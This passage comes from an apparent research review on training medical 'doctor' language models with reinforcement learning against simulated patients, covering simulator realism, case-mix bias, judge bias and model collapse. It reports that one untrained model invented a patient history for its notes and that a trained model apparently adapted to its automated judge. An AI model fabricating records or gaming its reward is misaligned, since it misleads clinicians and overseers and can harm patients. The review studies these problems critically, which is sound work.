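At the end, the doctor model submits the right diagnosis and a suitable management plan, and marks the case as an emergency. In the conversation, it tells the woman only that a clinician will see her shortly. This fits the reward, which deducts two points if the model reveals the clinician's plan. It is reasonable if a clinician takes over at once, but if nobody does, she may take another pill.

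Another example shows the same tension between a full history and speed. A man reported two short episodes of difficulty speaking, a possible warning of a stroke. The untrained model stopped early, advised emergency care and then invented a medical history for its notes. The trained model questioned him for about ten turns and recorded his real risk factors. Liévin and colleagues write that the questioning did not meaningfully delay emergency care, but elsewhere they say the questions came before the referral.

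### Results on the training rubric

The table compares the untrained and trained models on 200 new adversarial cases, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A diagnosis counts as good if it scores at least 4 out of 5.

| Result | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0% [75.5, 86.0] | 88.0% [83.5, 92.0] |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% [39.0, 52.5] | 31.5% [25.5, 38.0] |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% [59.0, 72.0] | 43.5% [37.0, 50.0] |
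| Took a contraindicated action | 21.5% [16.0, 27.5] | 16.5% [11.5, 21.5] |
| Assigned too low an urgency | 4.0% [1.5, 7.0] | 4.5% [2.0, 7.5] |

The clearest improvement is in critical questions. Missed red flags also fell substantially, but the trained model still missed a red flag in almost a third of the cases, despite the maximum penalty for doing so. It had little training on adversarial cases, which made up only 2% of the training mixture. In routine cases, good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%.

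Under-triage, or assigning too low an urgency, did not improve, but it was already rare. Even when they failed to identify or rule out the specific danger, both models usually assigned a suitable urgency and so sent the patient to the right place. A missed red flag could still leave the clinician without important information.

These tests used the same case generator, rubric and judge model as the training. Liévin and colleagues accept that the results mainly show the doctor model learned to raise its training score. A developer would need a different test to tell whether the consultations had improved in ways the rubric did not specify.

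They also tested whether the untrained model could achieve the same results with five complete, high-scoring consultations in its instructions. One version used the highest-scoring consultations from before training, and the other used examples from the top 10% of all consultations during training. The table shows results on 200 routine cases, with marks scaled from 0 to 1.

| Version | Management | Communication | History | Average turns |
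|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no examples | 0.825 | 0.508 | 0.401 | 16.8 |
| Examples from before training | 0.793 | 0.491 | 0.358 | not given |
| Best examples from training | 0.843 | 0.541 | 0.521 | 22.3 |
| ResidencyRL | 0.927 | 0.606 | 0.622 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model something that five examples could not. The best examples improved history taking more than half as much as ResidencyRL did, but improved management less than a fifth as much. They also led to the longest consultations.

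The comparison does not show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because Liévin and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the best consultations. In Note2Chat, SFT on the model's own best attempts improved its first diagnosis, and DPO on whole consultations then added nothing. A similar test here would show how much of the improvement needs GRPO and how much could come from fine-tuning on enough good examples.

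### Results on other tests

The strongest automated results beyond the training cases come from AMIE Mx, a test with 120 simulated patients who each have three visits. ResidencyRL trained only on single visits, but its management reasoning score on AMIE Mx rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, a gain of 8.3 points (confidence interval 7.3 to 9.4). Communication rose by 8.5 points (7.3 to 9.7) and clinical skills by 5.3 (4.3 to 6.3). Following guidelines and remembering earlier visits improved less. The combined score for diagnosis and management barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.7%.

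These gains are clear, but the test is not fully independent of the training. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge in both, and the training criteria for management build on those used in AMIE Mx. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure can stop being reliable once a model trains on it, but argue that improvement across several different tests is evidence that the model did not merely exploit the reward. Physicians also preferred the trained model in a blinded comparison, although the automated judge was biased towards that model.

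AgentClinic is a more independent test, with its own simulated patients and a score for the correct diagnosis instead of a long rubric. Accuracy rose from 81.4% [76.3, 86.5] to 85.6% [80.9, 90.2] on cases based on exam questions (p = 0.176), and from 53.5% [46.5, 60.5] to 60.0% [53.0, 66.5] on cases based on hospital records (p = 0.079). Neither difference is statistically significant. The trained model also used more turns on the hospital cases, averaging 15.8 instead of 11.2.

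CRAFT-MD presents the same cases in two ways, which makes it possible to separate better questioning from better diagnosis. When the model had to question a simulated patient before naming the disease, its accuracy rose from 58.1% before training to 62.8% after. When it received the full case description, its accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.5%. Liévin and colleagues report that neither gain is statistically significant, and they read the larger gain after questioning as a sign that the model had become better at gathering information. But most of that gain also appeared with the full description, when the model had no questions to ask. Accuracy was 23.2 percentage points lower with questioning than with the full description before training, and still 21.7 points lower after.

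## How simulated patients differ from human ones

Some researchers have examined simulated patients without training a doctor model. They check the simulated patients' answers against the hidden case, compare them with what people acting as patients say, or ask clinicians which conversations seem real.

### What real patients leave out

Real patients often give doctors an incomplete or misleading account. Liévin and colleagues, drawing on Levy and colleagues (2018) and others, write that patients describe their complaints vaguely, conceal the medicines they take, resist recommendations, overstate or understate their worries, and misjudge how severe their symptoms are. These habits are more pronounced among people who distrust medicine or have trouble understanding health information.

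A real woman with swollen lips might say only that she took "a blood pressure pill" because she has forgotten the name, thinks it doesn't matter, or doesn't want to admit that the pill is her husband's. A doctor would handle each of these differently, perhaps by asking her to fetch the packet or by explaining why the name is important. The simulated patient in ResidencyRL is vague only because it is reserved. It has the name in its instructions and gives it as soon as the doctor model asks the right question.

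Patient simulators are hard to judge because fidelity to the hidden case can conflict with realism. A simulated patient who forgets half the case may be more realistic than one who recalls every detail, but is wrong by the standard of the case. The audits below use different standards, and none compares simulated conversations with recordings of real patients in a clinic, which privacy rules make hard to obtain. The comparison is usually with people acting as patients.

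### Answering exactly what the doctor asked

Feng and colleagues tested several language models to choose one to play the patient for DoctorAgent-RL. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the answers on two measures, each starting at 1.0 and losing 0.2 per fault. The first penalises the patient for giving information the doctor did not ask for, and the second for leaving an essential detail out of an answer. Feng and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-7B because it gave the least unrequested information, came close to the best score for completeness and needed little compute. DeepSeek-V3 got the best score for completeness, but it had scored its own answers.

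This scoring rewards a simulated patient that answers every question fully and adds nothing, which few real people do. A real patient would lose marks on the first measure for mentioning a new pill while describing her breakfast, and on the second for forgetting to mention it when asked. A high score therefore shows that the program follows its instructions, which a simulator has to do, but not that it resembles a patient. Feng and colleagues accept that their simulated patient cannot fully reproduce the changing emotions and inconsistent descriptions of real people.

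*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated patients with human ones in outpatient referral in China, where patients go straight to a hospital and have to choose the right department. Three physicians played patients in 30 cases, as did GPT-4o and DeepSeek-2.5-Chat, all talking to the same doctor model. The study compared the length, confidence and coherence of their replies, and the number of turns the doctor model needed. GPT-4o was closer to the physicians than DeepSeek-2.5-Chat was on all four measures.

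Physicians, however, are unusual patients because they know which details matter and how to describe them, so they are probably easier to interview than most people. The confidence measure also favours decisive answers, although a real patient may have good reason to be unsure. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4o for their main experiments partly because its replies were more controlled and stable. That makes it easier to compare doctor models fairly, but it removes some of the variation found in a hospital.

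One physician also reviewed simulated conversations turn by turn. In a published example, the patient complains of two weeks of chest tightness and palpitations when walking. The physician noted that "no obvious chest pain" sounded more like a clinician than a patient. The patient also failed to mention that the symptoms had become more frequent over the past three days. This was a red flag, because chest tightness that comes on with exertion and is getting more frequent can precede a heart attack. Judged against the record, the omission was a fault, but the doctor model never asked whether the symptoms were getting more frequent, and many real patients would not have mentioned it either.

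Disclosure rules are the usual remedy for a simulated patient that says too much. In ResidencyRL, the patient may raise its main complaint and worries, but it reveals its medical history and medicines only when asked directly. If the doctor model asks several questions at once, the patient should answer only the first, in fewer than about 50 words. Before replying, the simulator checks its draft for eleven known faults, such as being too cooperative or knowing more than a patient plausibly would.

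The published conversation with the woman who has swollen lips shows how these rules can go wrong. When the doctor model asks for the name of her pill and how long she has taken it, she answers both. Later, it asks whether she smokes, drinks alcohol or uses drugs, and she replies, "No, nothing else." According to her hidden case, she has one or two drinks at weekends. She may have been answering only the part about smoking, as the rules require, but a doctor would record that she doesn't drink. One conversation cannot show how often this happens.

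### Agreeing with the doctor

Language models tend to agree with people and do what they ask, which makes it hard for them to play a patient who resists or deceives. In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) built a simulated patient to train counsellors who treat alcohol misuse. They attribute this tendency to training on human feedback, citing earlier work by Perez and colleagues.

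A simulated patient who agrees with a leading question can change the case. Suppose the doctor model asks the woman, "And your lips are itchy too, I suppose?" If she says yes, a food allergy looks more likely and a reaction to her pill less likely. The instructions for this patient describe her as extremely agreeable, which could also make the language model more likely to accept the suggestion. In the published conversation, she correctly denied itching, but the doctor model had asked a neutral question.

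Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, call simulated patients' tendency to accept a doctor's suggestions compliance bias. They instructed the doctor model Doctor-R1 to question several simulated patients and probe for weaknesses. Their own simulator scored 97.2 out of 100 for resisting the doctor's suggestions, compared with 86.4 to 94.9 for four earlier simulators. Without its memory system, it scored 69.2. The memory system also reduced the rate of invented content from 10.5% to 1.8%.

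The memory system breaks the hidden case into single facts and compares each draft reply with those facts and with everything the patient has already said. If the draft contradicts any of them or does not suit the patient's personality, the simulator writes a new one. Otherwise, the patient gives the reply, and the system adds any new details to its memory.

Saving new details keeps the simulated patient consistent, but it can also preserve a symptom that the doctor model introduced. If the case doesn't mention headaches and the doctor model suggests one, the patient can answer "yes" without contradicting the case, and then has a headache for the rest of the consultation. The high score suggests that this seldom happened in the tests. A perfect score may not be the right target, since real patients also sometimes go along with a doctor's suggestion.

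Simulated patients have to invent some answers, because no written case covers everything a doctor might ask. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, instructed their simulated patients to make up a relevant answer when the case had none. This is harmless if the doctor asks about a favourite food, but not if the invented answer points to a different disease.

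### Small errors that judges miss

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, checked individual facts on a much larger scale. They built simulated patients to test a chatbot that helps people with depression choose an antidepressant. In 500 conversations, GPT-4.1 played patients with 60 medical profiles derived from American health records. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified 8,210 medical concepts in the patients' replies, such as diagnoses and medicines, as accurate (96.6%), inaccurate (1.1%) or unsupported by the patient's profile (2.3%).

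To test the judge model, Shawon and colleagues replaced 292 of 1,786 sampled concepts with similar but clinically different ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension". A nurse and a psychology graduate marked the same sample. Agreement between the judge and the human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.78 for the whole sample but only 0.24 for the altered concepts.

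The two annotators agreed with each other only slightly better on the altered concepts (kappa 0.30), so the judge model was not much worse than people at this task. Kappa also tends to be low when most items belong in one category, and both the annotators and the judge marked most of the altered concepts as inaccurate. Even so, the 96.6% figure is much better evidence against gross errors than against subtle ones, and a subtle error can be decisive in history taking. A simulated patient who said "losartan" instead of "lisinopril" would sound just as natural, but losartan belongs to a different drug class and would no longer match the diagnosis in the hidden case.

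Most of the unsupported content the annotators found was minor symptoms and everyday medicines, such as ibuprofen and vitamins. Even these can matter because ibuprofen, for example, can cause swollen lips, so a simulated patient that falsely reports taking it can mislead the doctor model about the cause of that symptom.

Simulated patients invented more when they were given a distracted personality. With a cooperative patient, 0.4% of the concepts were unsupported, compared with 10.0% with a distracted one, who loses track of the question and mentions that her dog wouldn't eat. With a combative patient, 0.7% were unsupported, probably because the replies were short. A developer who adds distracted patients for realism may therefore also add false facts, unless a second check catches them.

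### Wordy, fluent and quick to recover

Other audits compare how simulated and human patients talk. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) covered patients with depression. It tested 14 simulators, each combining one of seven language models with one of two simulation methods. PATIENT-Ψ gives the patient a structured set of beliefs, emotions and behaviours, while Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into principles for the patient to follow. A language model played the counsellor. The human conversations came from actors and crowd workers.

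Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues compared ten language models with human actors in 21 consultations about respiratory complaints. They gave each model the clinician's words from the original transcript, so the models and the actors responded to the same 1,095 remarks. The table gives results from both studies, with ranges from the lowest-scoring simulator to the highest.

| Measure | Human | Simulated |
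|---|---|---|
| Words per message, depression | 18 | 64 to 319 |
| Words per sentence, depression | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Words per reply, respiratory | 12.9 | 11.8 to 89.7 |
| Interjections per reply, such as "um", respiratory | 1.12 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Similarity of reply to the clinician's words, respiratory | 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Emotionally neutral replies, respiratory | 69% | 51% on average |

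Length is probably the easiest difference to correct. In the respiratory consultations, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote replies about as long as the actors', while Mixtral's were almost seven times as long. The other differences were harder to correct. Every model used fewer interjections than the actors and kept its replies closer to what the clinician had just said. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, made little difference.

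Using the clinician's original words makes the comparison fair, but it also keeps the conversation from changing in response to the patient. If a simulated patient volunteered the answer to the next question, the clinician's next question stayed the same. The study therefore shows how the replies differ, but not how those differences would affect a consultation.

In these measurements, the models' replies contained more fear, disgust and sadness than the actors' did, although developers might expect simulated patients to be emotionally flat. A program assigned the emotion labels, which are rough. It classified 13.5% of the actors' replies as disgust, perhaps because patients with a chest complaint talk about phlegm. But Hoang and colleagues found a similar pattern in depression. At any given turn, about 30% to 50% of the human patients were emotionally neutral, whereas the simulated patients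 were hardly ever neutral after their first message.

The simulated patients with depression also recovered too quickly. Hoang and colleagues sorted the messages into stages, from being stuck in a problem to seeing it in a new way. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still stuck. The simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn, and the share of positive messages was rising quickly by the fourth. The counsellor model could have caused this, but the result was similar with a different one.

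Larger models were not reliably more realistic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resembled the human patients more closely than the larger gpt-oss-120b did under both methods. The best simulator combined PATIENT-Ψ with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and scored 61.8 out of 100. PATIENT-Ψ did better than Roleplay-doh with six of the seven language models and almost equally well with the seventh, so the method seems to matter more than model size.

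Twenty mental health professionals then compared pairs of excerpts from simulators at least four places apart in the ranking. The majority preferred the higher-ranked simulator in 92% of the comparisons. The professionals criticised the less realistic patients for being polished, self-reflective and too quick to offer solutions. They found patients who hesitated, corrected themselves and used simpler words more believable.

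One possible remedy is to train the simulator on human conversations instead of relying on instructions. Hoang and colleagues report that this made Eeyore, an earlier simulator of depression, more realistic. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar study of simulated school pupils, in which training on real tutoring dialogues worked better than instructions but still left clear differences from human pupils. In medicine, the available conversations are often acted, so a simulator trained on them would learn to imitate actors.

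### Slipping out of character

A simulated patient can also start in character and gradually lose it. Leins and colleagues measured this drift with a simulated student who has ADHD and tells a friend about the school day. Four language models played the student in 1,200 conversations, each with 14 student replies. At regular intervals, four judge models used a standard questionnaire to rate the symptoms visible in the latest part of the conversation.

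Repeating the full description of the character during the conversation reduced drift by 35% to 38%. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. A correction tailored to the student's recent behaviour worked best, reducing drift by 87%. To write it, a separate model compared the latest ratings with those from the start of the conversation, then gave instructions for the next reply. No method eliminated drift, and intervening only after drift appeared worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

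The 87% figure may be too favourable. The model that wrote the corrections received the judges' ratings for each symptom, and Leins and colleagues measured success with ratings from the same judges. Corrections aimed at those symptoms could improve the score even if the student became less natural in other ways. Using the method for training also takes a lot of compute, because several models have to monitor each conversation. Another option is to train the simulator itself to be consistent. Leins and colleagues cite Abdulhai and colleagues, who did this with reinforcement learning and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

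A simulated patient with a physical illness may drift from its character at a different rate from a simulated student with ADHD, but long consultations, such as those in ResidencyRL, give it time to drift. Difficult patients are probably most at risk, because a model's tendency to agree may make it drift from characters who behave in unexpected ways. The same tendency may partly explain why the simulated patients with depression recovered rapidly.

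### Convincing conversations, wrong population

A physician can judge from one conversation whether it is believable, but not whether the simulated patients are realistic as a group. Suppose three in ten real patients cannot name their blood pressure pill, while every simulated patient can. Each simulated conversation is believable, because most real patients can name theirs. A reviewer would find the error only by counting how many patients across many conversations cannot name the pill.

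Hoang and colleagues found that human patients with depression differed widely in how varied their vocabulary was. Almost all the simulated patients fell within a narrower and higher range, although each model had played many different people. A clinician comparing two excerpts would be unlikely to notice this.

Physicians can also misjudge what is real. *Patient-Zero* generates its patients from medical knowledge without using real records. In a blinded test, four physicians attributed 60.7% of the generated records to people rather than AI, compared with 75.0% of the real ones. Lai and colleagues explain that the physicians took complete, logical records for human work and incomplete or muddled ones for AI. The test used written records, but a similar preference for complete, logical accounts could lead physicians to approve of simulated patients who are easier to interview than real ones.

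The mix of illnesses can be wrong even if every case is sound. ResidencyRL takes its patients' ages, ethnic groups and locations from American statistics but draws their complaints evenly from 81 conditions. This gives the doctor model enough practice with rare and dangerous illnesses, but it also changes how likely an illness is given a symptom. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with a dangerous illness and 20% of patients with a harmless one. If the two illnesses are equally common among the simulated patients, 80% of those with the symptom have the dangerous one. In a real clinic where the harmless illness is 20 times as common as the dangerous one, the figure is only 17%.

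*Patient-Zero* follows real rates of disease more closely. Its overall figures for characteristics such as age, income and smoking did not differ significantly from the reference statistics. Lai and colleagues warn that this does not make the simulated population equivalent to a real one. A simulator can produce the right number of smokers and of people over 70 but still too many smokers over 70. The researchers checked some combinations, including smoking with age, but checking every combination is impossible.

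The simulated patients for the antidepressant chatbot were also simpler than real ones. Their profiles contained about eight clinical features on average, while a typical record in the source database contained about 99. Shawon and colleagues justify this by saying that a doctor and patient discuss only about five to seven items in an outpatient visit. But their method screens out features that are too strongly linked to each other, so it may leave out patients with illnesses that commonly occur together.

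Personas can fill some gaps in the population. Shawon and colleagues gave the same patients different levels of health literacy, the ability to understand and use medical information. One patient might report taking "20 milligrams" of fluoxetine daily, while another mentions "my morning pill". The chatbot matched 81.9% of medical concepts correctly for patients with high health literacy, but only 47.6% for those with limited literacy. If one patient in ten had limited literacy and the rest had high literacy, the chatbot would match about 78% of concepts, compared with about 65% if the groups were equal in size. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of patients the developer chooses.

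Human annotators usually recognised which persona a simulated patient was meant to have. This shows that the personas were distinct, but not that they resembled real people, and Shawon and colleagues have not yet tested them against real patients. The combative persona, for example, was rude, but 99.3% of the medical concepts it expressed were accurate, and its replies were as relevant to the questions as the cooperative persona's. A real patient who distrusts doctors might be polite but leave out much of their medical history.

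The adversarial patients in ResidencyRL come closer to this. In some cases, they play down an emergency, blame a harmless cause and resist advice to go to hospital. At the easiest level, the patient gives in after one direct question, while at the hardest it deflects direct questions and reveals the important details only after persistent, sympathetic questioning. Even so, the untrained doctor model's diagnoses were only slightly worse in adversarial cases than in routine ones, and the difference could be due to the illnesses rather than the patients' behaviour. Liévin and colleagues argue that their simulated patients cover the full range of realistic difficulty, from cooperative and articulate to evasive, but this doesn't mean that each kind of patient appears as often as it would in a clinic.

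## What changes when the synthetic data change

An unrealistic simulated patient does harm only if the doctor model learns something different from it than it would from a realistic one. Testing this requires an experiment that changes the patients, keeps the rest of the training the same and evaluates the trained model.

Synthetic data could change what a doctor model learns in four ways. Simulated patients who are too helpful may make probing unnecessary. An artificial mix of cases may change the model's estimates of how common diseases are. If one model family writes the cases, plays the patient and judges the result, nothing penalises that family's mistakes. Repeated training on generated text may reduce the number of rare presentations. The evidence for all four effects in doctor models is indirect. Experiments have shown that unrealistic simulated users weaken the training of general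 chatbots, and that repeated training on generated text removes rare findings from medical reports.

### The same training with different users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a general chatbot against several simulated users, changing only the simulator. The chatbot was a Qwen model with three billion parameters. Conversations ran for up to five exchanges, and two judge models scored each one.

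All the simulated users came from one larger Qwen model. In the simplest version, it followed instructions to play a user with a certain goal. A second version opened each conversation with a message from a real person, and a third had a personality trait, such as impatience. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the human messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

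The table's second column gives the share of checklist items that each trained chatbot met on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. The last two columns give judge scores out of 100 for the chatbots' conversations with two simulated users, the simplest one and one fine-tuned on human conversations not used in the training.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Score with simplest user | Score with unseen human-trained user |
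|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained chatbot) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Simplest role-play | 53.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 56.6% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-play with a personality | 57.7% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

With the simplest user, all the trained chatbots scored about the same, so testing only with that user would have suggested that the choice of training partner made no difference. With the unseen human-trained user, the gap between the best and worst trained chatbots was almost ten points. ProMed and ATPO passed only a lenient version of this check, because every replacement patient was a model following role-play instructions.

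Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the chatbots side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The chatbot trained with the simplest user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so people showed no clear preference for it. The chatbot trained with the human-based user won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% with the one trained with the simplest user (53.4 to 61.1).

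Even in tests with the unseen human-trained simulated user, the chatbot trained with the simplest simulated user led the untrained one by 12 points. The judge models that gave those scores had also supplied the training reward, so the chatbot may have learned to produce replies that they score highly. Changing the simulator is therefore a useful check, but it can still show progress that people don't notice.

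When Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model playing the user with a newer 32-billion-parameter one, the share of checklist items met rose from 57.7% to 59.2%, which was not a significant improvement. When the user model was instead trained on human data, enlarging it from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share from 60.7% to 64.8%. These results are discouraging for medical simulators such as ResidencyRL's, which rely on a strong model and detailed instructions.

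How far the result applies to medicine is uncertain. The human-trained user helped most with creative writing and editing, and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. A consultation needs both, since the diagnosis has a correct answer but the doctor model has to get the facts from the patient. The advantage of training with the human-trained user also grew as conversations with it went on, and medical consultations are often much longer than five exchanges.

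### Patients who make probing unnecessary

Suppose the simulated patient answers "lisinopril" in 98 of every 100 consultations when the doctor model asks about medicines. In the other two, the patient gives a vague answer that calls for a follow-up question. GRPO can reinforce the follow-up only in those two, and only if the model asks it in some attempts and not in others. Training therefore gives the model almost no practice at probing. If 30% of real patients answer vaguely, the model will deal with them much as it did before training.

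Helpful simulated users can make a task far easier, but unrealistic users can also make it too hard. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed model, GPT-5.5, on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test. It succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the users, so failures fell by more than half. When two small models without special training for the role played the users, the success rate was 15 to 16 percentage points lower than with real users.

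Phan and colleagues built a nine-billion-parameter simulated user from human conversations and people's explanations of why they had written each message. They also trained it in 13 awkward behaviours, including changing the requirements bit by bit and not cooperating with requests for clarification. They then trained one agent with this user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, in eight task environments. The first agent did better with all nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. This shows that the benefit carries over to other simulated users, which is weaker evidence than showing a benefit with people.

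Neither study isolates the effect of helpfulness. Human-based users also write less tidily, change their minds and lose patience, and any of these traits could have made the training more useful.

In medicine, Lai and colleagues (Doctor-R1) warn that a simulated patient who reveals everything at once or invents symptoms can produce misleading training data. They use detailed instructions and a judge model to catch such patients. The warning is reasonable, and Note2Chat's overly tidy written dialogues raise the same concern. But confirming it would require training one doctor model with the flawed patients and another without them.

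*TherapyGym* (2026) describes a small therapist model trained with GRPO on one simulated patient and tested with two others, with 20 sessions for each combination of therapist and patient. With both new patients, the trained therapist had higher average scores than the untrained one on all 11 parts of a rating scale for cognitive therapy, so the gains were not limited to the simulated patient used in training. However, the same judge model scored all the sessions, and the test does not show whether training with a less cooperative patient would have improved the therapist more.

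### Too many dangerous cases

Even if each simulated patient is realistic, there may be too many patients with one disease. The strength of a finding can be expressed as the number by which it multiplies the odds of the disease. If that number is 10, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the disease before and after the finding, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 10 \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the disease affects 20% of simulated patients. The odds before the finding are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The finding raises them to 2.5, a probability of 71%. If the disease affects 2% of real patients, the same finding raises the odds from 0.02 to 0.20, a probability of 17%.

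An artificial case mix can cause premature closure, because a doctor model could learn in simulation to make the diagnosis as soon as this finding comes up. The diagnosis would be right 71% of the time in training but 17% of the time in the clinic. To reach 71% in the clinic, the model would need a second, independent finding that multiplied the odds by about 12.

The consequences depend on how bad each mistake is. If missing the disease is ten times as bad as referring someone needlessly, the doctor model should refer any patient whose risk is above 9%. Both 71% and 17% are above that threshold, so the distorted estimate would not change the decision. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the model would refer many patients who should stay at home. The distortion may therefore do more harm in ordinary illnesses than in emergencies.

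Developers sometimes distort the mix of cases on purpose. ResidencyRL samples evenly from 81 complaints, so nail fungus comes up as often as a cough, and six of the 81 are requests to renew a prescription. Liévin and colleagues argue that a model trained only on common presentations might be unprepared for unusual ones, where mistakes are most serious.

The patient states the complaint at the start, so an excess of nail infections in the synthetic data need not affect how the doctor model interprets a cough. The mix of diseases behind each complaint matters more. A language model chooses the disease when it writes each case, at one of five difficulty levels. At the hardest level, a rare condition may look like a harmless one.

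Liévin and colleagues also adjust how often each type of case appears:

| Type of case | Share of available cases | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 87% | 83% |
| One hidden fact changes the diagnosis | 9% | 15% |
| Adversarial | 4% | 2% |

A synthetic case might hide the fact that a headache reached full strength in an instant, which suggests bleeding around the brain instead of migraine, or that a patient with a fever has travelled somewhere with malaria. The right question always changes the diagnosis in these cases, whereas most people with headaches in a clinic would say that theirs did not start so suddenly. A doctor model that practises on such cases could come to expect a hidden danger too often.

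The published results don't show this happening. The share of routine cases in which the judge model rated the urgency at least 4 out of 5 rose from 93.5% to 98.5% with training. But those test cases came from the same generator, so a model that overestimated danger to the same degree as the generator would look well calibrated. The doctor model also starts with some knowledge of how common different diseases are, and reinforcement learning may change that knowledge very little.

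Developers could keep the extra dangerous cases but give them less weight. If a type of case is ten times too common in training, each one could count for a tenth as much in the update. The doctor model would still train on many different emergencies, but they would have the right overall influence on when it stops asking questions. Developers would then have to penalise missed emergencies heavily enough, because Murphy and Saenz found that a model can improve its average score while doing worse for a small group of high-risk patients.

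### One model family in every role

In ResidencyRL, Gemini models filled every role, including checking the cases. Suppose these models had wrongly learned that lisinopril causes lip swelling only in the first weeks of treatment, when it can happen after years. Every case of this swelling would then feature a patient who had recently started the drug, as the woman with swollen lips had. If a patient who had taken it for five years did appear, the judge model might not lower the doctor model's score for ruling out the drug as the cause.

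Checks by several models catch fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. If the writer, the checker and the judge each missed 10% of errors, one error in a thousand would get past all three when their misses were independent, but one in ten would when they all missed the same errors.

As a partial safeguard, Liévin and colleagues base the symptoms in each case on DDXPlus, an existing dataset that links symptoms to diseases, so the case writer doesn't rely only on its own knowledge. They also warn that the system could converge on "shared blind spots" without outside clinical evidence.

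In Liévin and colleagues' data, clinicians preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 85 of 97 cases. In the other 12, the automated judge still gave the trained model a higher score, by a median of 0.31 points on a five-point scale. The researchers think this happened because training had optimised the model against similar automated scores. Both models belong to the Gemini family, so the bias is evidence that the trained model adapted to the judge, not that the judge scores Gemini models higher.

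Using models from several companies might not help much. Phan and colleagues tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as users, and all of them made the tasks too easy by almost the same amount. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the chatbot and all the simulated users it trained with came from the Qwen family, yet human data still made a large difference. Both results suggest that data from people matter more than a mixture of model families, but they concern only how users behave. A model from another company may be a better check for errors of medical fact, which neither study tested.

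*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (2025) reports, from experiments with images and captions, that adding more models to a loop of repeated training on generated data can worsen the resulting deterioration, unless the added models are frozen and were first trained on human data. A fixed patient simulator built on an ordinary language model meets both conditions, but a group of models that continually retrain on each other's consultations does not.

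### Repeated training on generated text

Rare presentations can disappear from synthetic data by chance alone. If a presentation occurs in one patient in 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 cases at that rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes it. A new model trained only on a set without it has no example to learn from, and will probably generate it even less often. Researchers call the deterioration over many rounds of such training model collapse.

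He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, measured this with medical documents. They trained a language model on human notes, had it write synthetic ones, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those alone. They repeated this for four generations. In one set of hospital notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the human text to 464 in the first synthetic generation and 222 in the fourth. They also examined a sample of fourth-generation radiology reports and found no mention of masses, nodules or fractures, though common findings such as pneumonia remained.

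Most of these experiments used GPT-2, a small and old model. Qwen3-8B, a much larger one, degraded differently when it was trained on notes about glaucoma, an eye disease. Its vocabulary more than tripled because it added irrelevant words, but its use of terms for the different types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%. A developer who monitored only the variety of words would have mistaken this for an improvement.

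In another experiment, the models wrote reports on real chest X-rays but learned the wording from the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that falsely reassured by stating "no acute findings" when a dangerous condition was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The models left out real problems more often but did not invent false ones more often. Some figures in the study conflict, including those for collapsed lungs, but the loss of other findings is large and appears in several kinds of document.

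He and colleagues then tried three remedies on radiology reports. They measured perplexity on human-written reports, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. After four generations without human data, perplexity had risen to 211.5, about 39 times its original value. It was only 8.2 when 25% of each generation's training data was human-written, and 6.2 when 75% was. Generating five times as much synthetic text made perplexity worse, at 346.6.

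Human data was less effective at keeping the reports varied. With 25% human data, the model's reports used 43 different words, compared with 62 without any. Keeping only the synthetic reports closest to human ones and the most unusual human reports raised the count to 93, still far below the thousands in the original reports.

This design is close to a worst case, because the main experiments discarded all earlier data at each generation. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and by others, that prevented collapse by training each new model on the original human data plus everything generated since.

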